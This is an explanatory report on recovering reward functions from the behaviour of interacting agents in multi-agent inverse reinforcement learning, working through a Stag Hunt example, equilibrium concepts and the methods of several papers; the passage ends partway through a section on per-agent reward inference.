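# When rewards can be recovered from the behaviour of several interacting agents, and when they cannot

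## What recovering rewards from interacting agents involves

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the inverse problem for a single agent that behaves optimally. But much of the behaviour one would like to explain comes from agents that affect one another, such as drivers at a junction, bidders in an auction or robots in a warehouse. An observer sees only what each agent does, which depends both on what that agent wants and on what the others do.

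### One agent

The usual model of a single agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The state then changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities are called the dynamics. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total discounted reward the agent receives by following it from there. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

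Reward recovery means inferring an agent's unknown reward function from demonstrations, which are records of the agent's states and actions. Even unlimited demonstrations of a perfectly optimal agent are consistent with many reward functions.

A constant reward is consistent with any observed behaviour, because every policy is optimal when every action in every state gives the same reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of further experiments can rule this reward out. They add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to mistake some other agents for indifferent ones, since an indifferent agent may happen to behave like any other.

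Rescaling a reward by any positive α and adding any constant c also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Amin and Singh prove that this holds for R and αR + c in every environment. Adding c at each step changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), and multiplying by α scales the differences between policies without reordering them. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states therefore give the same incentives as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

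Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for −φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. So an observer who watches a robot roll straight to its charger cannot tell whether it gets a reward for arriving, or gets a little for each step closer and loses it for each step away. Mario Martin's university lecture slides list shaping, constant rewards and multiples (R and 5R) as the standard sources of ambiguity. If the observer writes the shaped reward as a function of state and action only, the added term contains an average over next states, which depends on the dynamics. The terms may therefore no longer cancel when the reward is reused in a world with different dynamics.

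Two substantively different rewards may also lead to the same behaviour in the one environment the observer has seen. A commuter who takes the motorway every morning may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and the observer could tell which only by seeing the commuter choose a route on a different road map. Amin and Singh treat shifts and rescalings of the reward as a superficial and unavoidable matter of representation. Their concern is the ambiguity in the commuter example, which observing behaviour in new environments can reduce.

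Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favour recovering the reward over copying the behaviour because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy doesn't specify what to do in states the demonstrator never visited, whereas an agent with the right reward can plan there, and may do better than a clumsy demonstrator. Sometimes the reward is itself the goal, as when someone wants to learn a person's preferences, an example Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But someone who needs only a competent driver on the same roads doesn't need the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, though they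 note that it may never recover that reward.

### Several agents

A Markov game models several interacting agents. All the agents act at once, and the current state s and their joint action (the list of all their actions) determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives. For two players with actions a and b, player 1's reward is R¹(s, a, b) and player 2's is R²(s, a, b). Each player has a separate policy over their own actions, μ(a | s) for player 1 and ν(b | s) for player 2.

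Player 1's best policy now depends on player 2's, so "optimal" needs a new definition. The most common choice is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If player 2's policy is fixed, it becomes part of player 1's environment, and player 1 faces an ordinary decision problem, called the induced single-agent problem. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent behaves optimally in its own induced problem.

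A small game will serve as an example throughout. Two hunters choose, at the same moment and without talking, to hunt Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag each gets 3; if both choose Hare each gets 1; if they differ both get 0. (In the usual telling a lone hare hunter still eats. With 0 the arithmetic is easier.)

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

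The game has two pure equilibria, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare), in which neither hunter randomises or can gain by switching alone. Switching alone lowers a hunter's payoff from 3 to 0 at (Stag, Stag) and from 1 to 0 at (Hare, Hare), though both hunters prefer (Stag, Stag). The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either hunter would gain by switching alone. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag a quarter of the time and is indifferent between the two actions.

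Suppose an observer who does not know the payoffs repeatedly sees (Stag, Stag). The observer learns one inequality about player 1, that its reward for Stag is at least as high as its reward for Hare when player 2 hunts Stag. The observer learns nothing about player 1's rewards when player 2 hunts Hare. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the reward having more entries than the policy. With |S| states, |A| actions for player 1 and |B| for player 2, player 1's reward consists of |S||A||B| numbers, while its policy supplies only |S||A|. With a single state and ten actions each, there are 100 unknown rewards but only ten probabilities, of which nine are free.

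The second player also brings a form of ambiguity with no single-agent equivalent. Add to player 1's reward a bonus that depends on player 2's action alone, say 10 whenever the partner hunts Stag. In a game played once, player 1 cannot influence the bonus and so has no reason to act differently. Taken to the extreme, a reward that depends on nothing but the partner's action fits any behaviour of player 1 whatever, just as a constant does, without being constant. (Over several states the bonus can matter, since player 1 may steer towards states in which the partner tends to trigger it.)

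The first extension of inverse reinforcement learning to several agents, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010), assumed a central controller rather than an equilibrium. It studied traffic signals at four neighbouring intersections, with the controller picking the joint action that maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. This turns the group into one large agent, so the single-agent theory carries over with little change, including the useless solution in which all rewards are zero. The assumption is natural for signals that a city runs from one office, but it would be wrong for the hunters. A controller would never choose (Hare, Hare) if the hunters preferred stags, so an observer who saw that outcome would have to conclude that they like hares at least as much, when they may only have failed to trust each other.

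### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents do not always choose their best action, and their lapses carry information. A quantal response equilibrium is an equilibrium of noisy agents, each of which chooses better actions more often but not always. In the common logit form, player 1 chooses action a in state s with probability

μ(a | s) = exp(Q̄(s, a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q̄(s, a′)/λ), where Q̄(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b).

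Here Q(s, a, b) is the total discounted reward player 1 expects if the joint action is (a, b) now and both players follow their policies afterwards. Q̄ averages Q over the opponent mix, the probabilities with which the other player chooses its actions. The noise parameter λ sets how random the choices are. When λ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows, the probabilities even out. Some papers use λ for the inverse, so a high λ means less random choices. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version, future values also include a bonus of −λ log μ(a | s) for randomness, and the formula gives exactly the optimal policy for an agent that receives this bonus.

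Suppose the hunters have noise parameters of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. In an early draft of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give the resulting equilibrium (with λ in the inverse sense): player 1 hunts Stag 78% of the time and player 2 does so 89% of the time. Against a partner who hunts Stag 89% of the time, player 1 expects 3 × 0.89 = 2.67 from Stag and 0.11 from Hare. Dividing the difference, 2.56, by player 1's noise of 2 gives 1.28, and e^1.28 is about 3.6, so player 1 is about 3.6 times as likely to hunt Stag as Hare, which matches the 78%. An observer can run the same calculation backwards, from the observed odds to the difference in expected payoffs. Noisy behaviour therefore reveals how much better Stag is, whereas perfectly rational hunters would reveal only that it was at least as good. The observer must know λ, though, because doubling the rewards and the noise together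 leaves the behaviour unchanged.

In a game like the Stag Hunt, the quantal response equilibrium is unique only when there is enough noise, although Freihaut and Ramponi present it as unique and count this among its main attractions over Nash. When the noise level λ is 1 for both hunters, there is a single equilibrium, in which each chooses Stag about 94% of the time. When λ is 0.25, there are three, with Stag at about 3%, 13% and nearly 100%. (The equilibria are the solutions of p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/λ)), where p is the probability of Stag.)

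### What counts as success

Papers in this field use "recovered" in at least four senses, three of which are described here. In the weakest sense, a recovered reward explains the demonstrations, meaning that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium under that reward. A second sense is statistical and uses the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one, which researchers can compute only in experiments where the true reward is known. The strictest sense is identification, which means that only one reward is possible given the demonstrations, up to changes that do not matter, typically an added constant. This report later discusses which games allow identification.

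The remaining standard concerns what happens when someone uses the reward. Train policies on it, put them into the true game, and measure the Nash gap, the most any one agent could gain, under the true rewards, by deviating from them. For a set of policies π̂ it is

E(π̂) = max over agents i, max over policies πⁱ, of Vⁱ(πⁱ, π̂⁻ⁱ) − Vⁱ(π̂),

where Vⁱ is agent i's value and π̂⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' policies. The gap is zero exactly when π̂ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. A related but more demanding test pairs the trained agent with partners it has not met. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against naively learned rewards, and new partners are a natural place for such rewards to fail.

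The Stag Hunt shows how far these standards diverge. Each row below gives one hunter's reward, and the other hunter's is the same with the roles swapped. Every reward explains demonstrations of (Stag, Stag). The Nash gap listed is the largest among the pure equilibria of that row's game.

| Reward | Both Stag | Own Stag, partner Hare | Own Hare, partner Stag | Both Hare | Correlation with truth | Pure equilibria | Nash gap |
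|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both Stag; both Hare | 0 |
| Doubled, plus 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | both Stag; both Hare | 0 |
| Bonus of 10 if partner hunts Stag | 13 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.58 | both Stag; both Hare | 0 |
| Both-Hare entry slightly negative | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.93 | both Stag | 0 |
| Mismatch allowed | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | 0.12 | both Stag; either mismatch | 3 |

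The reward with the bonus correlates only moderately with the true reward, but it is perfect for strategic purposes because it preserves every equilibrium. The reward with a slightly negative entry has a correlation of 0.93 and also passes the Nash-gap test. But an agent trained on it will always hunt Stag, even with a partner who always hunts Hare, and so gets 0 when it could have got 1. The wrong sign on that single entry causes this mistake but barely lowers the correlation. The reward in the last row comes from Freihaut and Ramponi's draft. Two agents trained on it may settle on (Stag, Hare), although in the true game the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching.

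Readers therefore need to know which standard a result met. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their learner found the correct reward function. They measured how often its policy matched the expert's and how many vehicles were waiting at the intersections, which was far fewer under the learner than under the expert. But the expert was a hand-written list of rules for each signal, with no reward function behind it, so there was no correct reward function to find. The traffic result is still evidence that the learned rewards were useful.

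### Three ways to fail

A method can fall short of these standards for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is ambiguity, the uncertainty about rewards that would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. For example, observing (Stag, Stag) a million more times will not reveal what a hunter gets for hunting hares alongside a partner. Only different evidence (another equilibrium, noisier agents, a changed environment) or an assumption about the form of the reward can help.

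Recovery can fail because the observer has seen too little data. In the noisy hunters example, Player 2 chooses Hare 11% of the time, so an observer who watches 20 rounds has roughly a one-in-ten chance of never seeing that choice. The observed odds of Stag against Hare are then infinite, and so is the payoff difference that the formula returns. Watching more rounds fixes this. In larger games, the difficulty is getting demonstrations that cover enough of the space of states and joint actions, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

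A method can require too much computation to be practical even when the data are sufficient to determine the rewards. Each of the four traffic signals had 81 possible states, given three levels of traffic for each of four light settings. Together they had 81⁴ joint states, about 43 million, which was too many for one joint optimisation, so Natarajan and colleagues solved for each signal separately and combined the results in the controller. Without a controller, a method also has to find equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general-sum Markov games, those in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. A method that tests each candidate reward by solving the game it defines has to repeat this computation for every candidate.

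## The case for modelling the equilibrium the agents play

Finding an equilibrium can be intractable, but checking whether given policies form one is easy. An analyst who knows every agent's policy only has to compare each one with its alternatives while holding the others fixed. To recover rewards, the analyst can therefore specify the kind of equilibrium the agents play, then search for rewards under which the observed play is an equilibrium of that kind.

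The main argument for modelling the equilibrium is that agents adapt to one another. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, imagine a spectator at a two-player soccer match who later wants to play against one of the players under different conditions, where a player is less likely to lose the ball in a collision. The opponent will then play differently. A spectator who had treated the players' policies as fixed features of the environment would expect the old behaviour, but one who had learned the rewards could compute the new equilibrium. The argument is weaker when there are many agents. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, note that in a market with many traders the others' actions tend to cancel out, so one trader can reasonably treat them as noise.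 When a few large traders dominate, each has to anticipate what the others will do.

### Equilibrium conditions as constraints on rewards

The 2014 paper deals with two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players follow minimax policies, each of which secures the best value a player can guarantee against any opponent. In such a game a pair of minimax policies is also a Nash equilibrium. If V(s) is player 1's value in state s, the policies μ and ν are minimax exactly when, in every state,

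Σ_b ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b) ≤ V(s) for every action a of player 1, and

Σ_a μ(a | s) Q(s, a, b) ≥ V(s) for every action b of player 2.

At equilibrium, player 1 cannot raise the value by switching to any single action, and player 2 cannot lower it. When the policies and dynamics are known, V solves V = r̄ + γGV, where r̄ is the expected immediate reward in each state and G contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policies. Hence V = (I − γG)⁻¹ r̄, so V and Q are linear in the unknown reward. The equilibrium conditions therefore become linear inequalities in the reward, which a computer can solve without solving a game.

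With ten actions per player, 20 inequalities constrain the 100 unknown rewards in each state, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. Lin and colleagues choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities by using a Gaussian prior with mean m (the analyst's initial guess) and covariance Σ (which rewards the analyst expects to vary together). Their estimate is the reward r that minimises ½(r − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − m) subject to the inequalities, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

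In the hunters' game, the prior determines how the estimated rewards change to fit the observed play. Suppose an analyst initially believes that, with a partner who hunts Stag, the reward is 1 for Stag and 2 for Hare. The analyst then sees (Stag, Stag), which requires Stag's reward to be at least as high as Hare's. The closest rewards to the analyst's initial values are then 1.5 for both. The two rewards for a partner who hunts Hare change only if the prior's covariance links them to these two.

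The prior's covariance mattered a great deal in the soccer experiment. Two players move on a 4 × 5 grid and score by dribbling the ball into the goal or by shooting, and a shot's chance of success depends on where the shooter stands. Lin and colleagues computed the minimax policies, gave their method the complete policies, and tried six priors. A "strong" covariance encoded the assumption that the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's position and that all other actions in a state earn the same reward. With the vaguest prior mean, adding this structure cut the average error in the recovered shooting probabilities from 0.45 to 0.07. Improving the mean as far as possible without the structure reduced the error only to 0.21.

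An agent then planned with each recovered reward and played 10,000 rounds against an opponent who knew the true one, under ball-exchange rates that differed from the one in the demonstrations. With the strong covariance, the agent won between 49% and 51% of the decided games, whatever the prior mean. With the vaguest mean and no structure, it won none, while an agent that moved at random won about a fifth. Thus a reward can satisfy every equilibrium condition and still make an agent that plans with it play worse than one that moves at random. The good results came from the equilibrium conditions together with a correct assumption about the form of the reward.

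The method also assumes that each reward the analyst considers has a unique minimax equilibrium and that the analyst knows both policies completely. In the version of the model in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), each player also knows the other's rewards exactly. Lin and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume complete knowledge of the policies, because finitely many observed actions never determine a randomised policy exactly.

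General-sum games add a further problem, since one game may have several equilibria with different values. In the 2018 paper, the analyst therefore specifies a narrower solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which joint behaviour counts as a solution of the game. The table applies some of these concepts, with plain Nash for comparison, to a single observation of (Stag, Stag). R(Stag, Hare) is player 1's reward when player 1 hunts Stag and player 2 hunts Hare.

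| Assumed concept | Definition | What (Stag, Stag) implies |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nobody gains by switching alone | R(Stag, Stag) ≥ R(Hare, Stag) |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and nobody loses if the other player switches | As for Nash, and R(Stag, Hare) ≥ R(Stag, Stag) |
| Coordination equilibrium | Nash, and everyone gets their highest possible payoff | R(Stag, Stag) is at least as high as every other entry |
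| Utilitarian cooperation | The joint action with the highest total payoff | The two players' total is highest at (Stag, Stag) |
| Utilitarian Nash | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | As for Nash, and no other equilibrium has a higher total |

A fifth concept in the paper, the utilitarian correlated equilibrium, resembles utilitarian Nash but lets the players coordinate through a shared signal. Narrower concepts can reveal more about the rewards from the same play. Under coordination, but not under plain Nash, observing (Stag, Stag) rules out the possibility that both hunters would rather be hunting hares. Under utilitarian cooperation, however, play reveals only the sum of the two rewards, so the inferred split between the players depends entirely on the prior. The paper treats the utilitarian concepts as having a unique solution in any game, but this holds only if there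 are no ties. If stags and hares were worth the same, the hunters' two pure equilibria would have equal total rewards.

Lin and colleagues prove that linear inequalities exactly capture adversarial equilibria, coordination equilibria and cooperation, so the Gaussian method carries over to all three. For utilitarian equilibria, their inequalities exactly capture only the requirement that the observed behaviour be an equilibrium. To favour rewards under which the observed equilibrium is also the best one, they maximise its total value minus a penalty for the improvement that one step of full cooperation would bring. This heuristic is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that the observed equilibrium is the best one under the recovered rewards.

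The methods were tested on two small grid games in which agents try to get home, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the agents played a utilitarian Nash equilibrium and the analyst assumed that they did, the measured error was zero in both games, compared with 0.27 and 0.28 for a single-agent method that treated the other player as part of the environment. But the analyst also assumed beforehand that rewards were sparse and depended mainly on reaching home, which was true of the actual rewards.

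The same paper returns to soccer and assumes only that the players reach an adversarial equilibrium, not that the game is zero-sum. This weaker assumption still holds, because every minimax equilibrium of a zero-sum game is adversarial. With the best prior, an agent using the recovered reward again did as well as one that knew the true reward. With the vaguest mean and the strong covariance, it lost 38% of games and won 20% when every collision made a player lose the ball. The 2014 method had reached parity with much the same information plus the knowledge that the game was zero-sum, so the stronger assumption, which was correct here, helped.

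### Matching regrets without identifying the reward

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour may not need to know which of the possible rewards is true. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) studies one-shot games in which each player's utility (the reward in such a game) is a weighted sum of features. The analyst can measure the features but does not know the weights w. For a driver choosing a route, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent in queues.

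The players may coordinate, as drivers do at a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player expects to gain by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players act independently. The gain from a particular kind of disobedience, such as taking the motorway whenever the signal recommends the coast road, is the player's regret for not deviating in that way. Waugh and colleagues require that, for every possible w, the predicted behaviour has no more regret than the observed behaviour. This covers the true w even though nobody knows it, so if the observed play is within ε of a correlated equilibrium under the true utility, the prediction is too. Conversely, they prove that any prediction that breaks the requirement is worse than the observed play under some w, which might be the true one.

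Checking every w sounds impossible. But regret is linear in w, so the requirement reduces to finitely many linear constraints. For each deviation f, the regret features of the prediction σ̂ must equal some weighted average of the regret features of the observed behaviour σ:

r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_f(g) r_g(σ), where the weights η_f(g) are non-negative and sum to 1.

Many distributions over joint actions usually satisfy these constraints. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the constraints. It has the form

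σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f r_f(a | θ_f)),

so a joint action becomes less likely the more a player would have gained by deviating from it. The fitted θ_f look like utility weights, but there is a separate vector for each deviation. The method therefore doesn't return one reward function per player, and the guarantee concerns behaviour only.

In exchange, the method needs little data. The number of observations that is enough grows with the logarithm of the number of deviations, whereas the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Seven drivers with four routes each have 16,384 joint actions but only 84 ways to switch one recommended route for another. By the paper's bound, about 370 observations are enough to estimate every regret to within a tenth of its possible range, with 95% confidence, for any given utility function. In a simulation of this size, the method came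 close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. A model that counted joint actions needed 10,000 observations to overtake it.

The gains were smaller on real data. A version of the method predicted hotel openings and closures by six chains in Texas with 6.3% less error than a model without features, while a single-agent inverse method had 4.3% less error than the same model. The comparison supports modelling the interaction, but it can't show whether the fitted utilities resemble the chains' actual motives.

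### Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far need known dynamics, small state spaces or one-shot games. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces MA-AIRL, which uses neural networks to learn a reward for each agent and is designed for large Markov games with unknown dynamics.

Yu and colleagues want to choose the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable, so they need a formula for the probability of joint behaviour given rewards. A Nash equilibrium is unsuitable because it gives clearly suboptimal actions zero probability. A quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes but defines the policies only implicitly, as solutions to a set of equations. Yu and colleagues therefore introduce the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

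In a one-shot game, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE) can be described as the result of two players taking turns to revise their actions. Player 1 responds to player 2's current action b by choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(r¹(a, b)/λ), and player 2 then responds to player 1's new action in the same way. (Here λ is the noise level. The paper uses λ for its inverse but sets it to 1, where the two conventions agree.) After many revisions, the frequencies of the joint actions settle into a fixed distribution, which is the LSBRE. Each set of rewards has exactly one LSBRE because any joint action can eventually follow any other.

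When the noise is 1, the hunters' LSBRE puts 81% probability on (Stag, Stag), 11% on (Hare, Hare) and 4% on each mismatch. The choices are correlated, since a hunter chooses Hare 15% of the time overall but 73% of the time when the partner does. In the quantal response equilibrium with the same noise, the hunters choose independently, and both choose Hare in about 0.4% of rounds.

If the hunters do behave this way, an observer learns more than if they played a quantal response equilibrium. The log odds of Stag against Hare are 3 in rounds where the partner hunts Stag and −1 in rounds where the partner hunts Hare. These equal the true payoff differences.

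For a Markov game with T steps, Yu and colleagues build the equilibrium backwards from the last step, where the agents face a one-shot game. At each earlier step, Q, which also includes future rewards and a bonus for future randomness, replaces the immediate reward. Yu and colleagues prove that each agent's policy is optimal, given what the others do, for an agent that receives this bonus. This result connects the problem to single-agent maximum-entropy methods.

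#### Avoiding the joint likelihood

The settled distribution generally has no formula, so the analyst still cannot compute the probability of a joint action directly. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did given what the others did. For rewards with parameters ω, they maximise

Σ_i log π_i(a_i | a_−i, s; ω_i)

over all demonstrated steps, where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions. For a round of (Hare, Hare), this multiplies player 1's probability of Hare given player 2's Hare by the same quantity for player 2. Each factor involves the alternatives of one agent only. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but the pseudolikelihood needs just ten sums of five terms.

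Over many steps, each agent's part still contains a sum over all possible runs of the game. MA-AIRL estimates this sum from simulated runs. For each agent i it trains a policy q_i, which generates the runs, and a discriminator, which tries to tell demonstrated behaviour from generated behaviour. The discriminator has a fixed form,

D_i(s, a) = exp(f_i(s, a)) / (exp(f_i(s, a)) + q_i(a_i | s)),

and f_i is the only part of it that learns. Suppose q_i chooses an action half the time and exp(f_i) is 0.8. Then D_i is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, so the discriminator leans towards the demonstrations. The policy's training reward is log D_i − log(1 − D_i), which simplifies to f_i − log q_i, here about 0.47, and so training makes the action more frequent.

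MA-AIRL fixes the form of the discriminator to preserve information about the reward. In ordinary adversarial imitation, when the policy succeeds, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and retains no information about the reward. In MA-AIRL the output can also reach one half, but f_i then equals log q_i, which still shows which actions the agent prefers.

What f_i records may include potential shaping, the extra terms that cancel over a run. MA-AIRL therefore splits it into

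f_i(s, a, s′) = g_i(s, a) + γh_i(s′) − h_i(s),

where g_i is the reward estimate and h_i is meant to absorb the shaping. Yu and colleagues cite single-agent work in which, under suitable assumptions, the two functions recover the true reward and value up to a constant. They do not prove this for several agents. If the dynamics are deterministic, the state and joint action fix the next state, so a g_i that takes both as inputs can reproduce any shaping term by itself and the split is not unique.

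The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies in the environment and record what happens.
2. Draw samples from these runs and from the demonstrations.
3. Update each agent's g_i and h_i so that its discriminator separates the two sets better.
4. Update each policy by reinforcement learning, using either g_i or log D_i − log(1 − D_i) as its reward.

Yu and colleagues used 200 demonstrated episodes of 50 steps each and first trained the policies to copy them, which reduces the exploration needed. The rewards they learned correlated better with the true rewards than those from a multi-agent imitation method.

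#### What the theorem covers

The theorem behind MA-AIRL assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from the LSBRE of some unknown rewards and that each agent's conditional probabilities are differentiable in its reward parameters. Yu and colleagues also assume throughout that the demonstrators' policies form a unique LSBRE. Under these assumptions, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the gradient of the pseudolikelihood has a zero that tends to the maximiser of the true likelihood.

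This result is narrower than reward recovery. The equation may have other solutions, and several rewards may maximise the likelihood. The theorem also does not establish whether the adversarial training finds the right solution or how many demonstrations it needs. Freihaut and Ramponi note that MA-AIRL aims to find a single reward function and does not analyse the whole set of rewards that fit.

The proof has a further gap when the agents' rewards differ. It shows that the gradient vanishes at the true rewards if the probabilities with which agents revise their actions match the conditional probabilities in the settled distribution. The two sets of probabilities match when all agents share one reward, as the hunters do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may not match otherwise, and rely on results that they nearly match when learned from a large dataset.

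In matching pennies they are far apart. Player 1 wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2's payoffs are the reverse. With a noise of 1, a player who revises picks the winning side 88% of the time. If a randomly chosen player revises at each turn, the two pull in opposite directions and the coins match half the time. The pseudolikelihood then fits a reward of zero, while the true rewards predict 88%, so the gradient at the true rewards isn't zero. (The exact likelihood could not find the stakes either, because play is uniform whatever they are.)

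The algorithm also departs from the theory. Its policies q_i choose actions independently given the state, so they cannot reproduce the correlated play that LSBRE predicts. In Yu and colleagues' listing of the algorithm, the reward estimate takes only the agent's own action as input, although the preceding equations use the joint action. Such an estimate could not represent that hunting Stag is rewarded only when the partner does the same.

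### When the assumed equilibrium is wrong

All of these methods depend on an assumption about how the agents play, and more data cannot correct a wrong one. For example, if the hunters are stuck on (Hare, Hare), assuming a utilitarian Nash equilibrium can lead us to mistake distrust for a liking for hares, just as assuming a central controller can. Plain Nash implies only that Hare is at least as good as Stag when the partner hunts Hare, which is true. The utilitarian concept is narrower, so it is more informative when it is right.

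The choice between noisy equilibria matters too. Suppose the hunters choose independently, as in the quantal response equilibrium, and an analyst with unlimited data fits an LSBRE. Each hunter chooses Stag 94% of the time whatever the partner does in that round. The analyst estimates the payoff difference between Stag and Hare for each partner action from these odds, and gets 2.76 both times. The true differences are 3 when the partner chooses Stag and −1 when the partner chooses Hare, and their average weighted by the partner's behaviour is 0.94 × 3 − 0.06 × 1 = 2.76. The second estimate has the wrong sign, so an agent trained on it would keep hunting stags beside a partner who never joins in.

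Lin and colleagues compared methods that use the correct equilibrium concept with an older method that always assumes a Nash equilibrium. Their comparison can't separate the error caused by assuming the wrong equilibrium from the error caused by a poor rule for choosing rewards. The older method had errors of 0.08 to 0.11 on all the grid games, whereas the methods with the correct concept stayed below 0.03. But the older method did no better when the agents did play a Nash equilibrium (0.10 in both games) than when they cooperated to maximise their total reward (0.10 and 0.11). It also chose among the possible rewards by a different rule, which could account for the gap.

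Lin and colleagues hold that the analyst must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. They suggest taking it from the setting, such as cooperation for a basketball team and an adversarial equilibrium for two competing power suppliers. But actions can rule out some concepts. If the hunters' choices are still correlated after the analyst accounts for everything both could see, they are not playing independently, and neither Nash nor quantal response fits. If the choices are independent given that information, the LSBRE above does not fit. Such a test cannot confirm a concept, and people who reason only a few steps ahead may not be in any equilibrium.

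Another response is to assume less. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the approach of Waugh and colleagues tolerates some errors about how the players coordinate. In their simulation, the drivers played a correlated equilibrium that maximised total welfare, which violates the paper's assumption that players care only about regret. The method still predicted better than the alternatives when data were scarce. It also did better than logistic regression after the researchers added a road, added a driver, made fuel matter more or simulated construction. This is good evidence that predictions can stay accurate under mild misspecification, but Waugh and colleagues did not test whether the recovered rewards do.

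Freihaut and Ramponi raise a different objection, that rewards fitted to one observed Nash equilibrium may create or destroy other equilibria of the game. Noise helps because it makes every action occur sometimes, and LSBRE also removes any doubt about which equilibrium the rewards imply. But LSBRE makes some real behaviour almost impossible. At a noise of 0.25, the hunters' LSBRE puts 99.97% on (Stag, Stag), so it can't explain well a pair who are stuck hunting hares. Quantal response equilibrium with the same noise can, because in one of its three solutions both hunters almost always hunt hares.

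Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* that methods such as MA-AIRL often struggle to recover rewards that explain the demonstrations, especially in general-sum games. They keep a noisy best-response condition, which they credit to Yu and colleagues, but have each agent respond to the others' average behaviour instead of their actual actions. This suits hunters who choose without seeing each other, and it lets an analyst study each agent in its own induced single-agent problem.

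## The case for inferring each agent's reward separately

A Nash equilibrium requires each agent to behave optimally in the single-agent problem it faces when the other agents' policies are held fixed. An analyst who knows those policies can state the requirement on agent 1 using only agent 1's reward. The analyst can therefore recover the rewards one agent at a time with ordinary single-agent methods, without computing an equilibrium. Fu and colleagues worked out this argument in 2021. They also found its main weakness: the recovered rewards can fail when an agent meets new partners.

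### One decision problem per agent

Their procedure is the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction. In a Markov game the analyst first estimates every agent's policy, for instance by training a network to predict each agent's action from the state. Then, for each agent in turn, the analyst holds the other policies fixed and builds the induced single-agent problem. For player 1 in a two-player game, its dynamics and reward are

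P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) and R̄(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b).

A single-agent method then finds a reward that explains player 1's behaviour in this problem.

The reduction lets an analyst solve N separate reinforcement-learning problems for each candidate reward instead of an N-player game. It also works when the game has several equilibria, whereas Yu and colleagues' MA-AIRL assumes there is only one.

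The guarantees depend on a property that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. It requires a policy trained on the recovered reward to earn as much as the demonstrator's policy, to within ε, under every reward in the class the analyst considers. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, because a policy trained on it could do anything.

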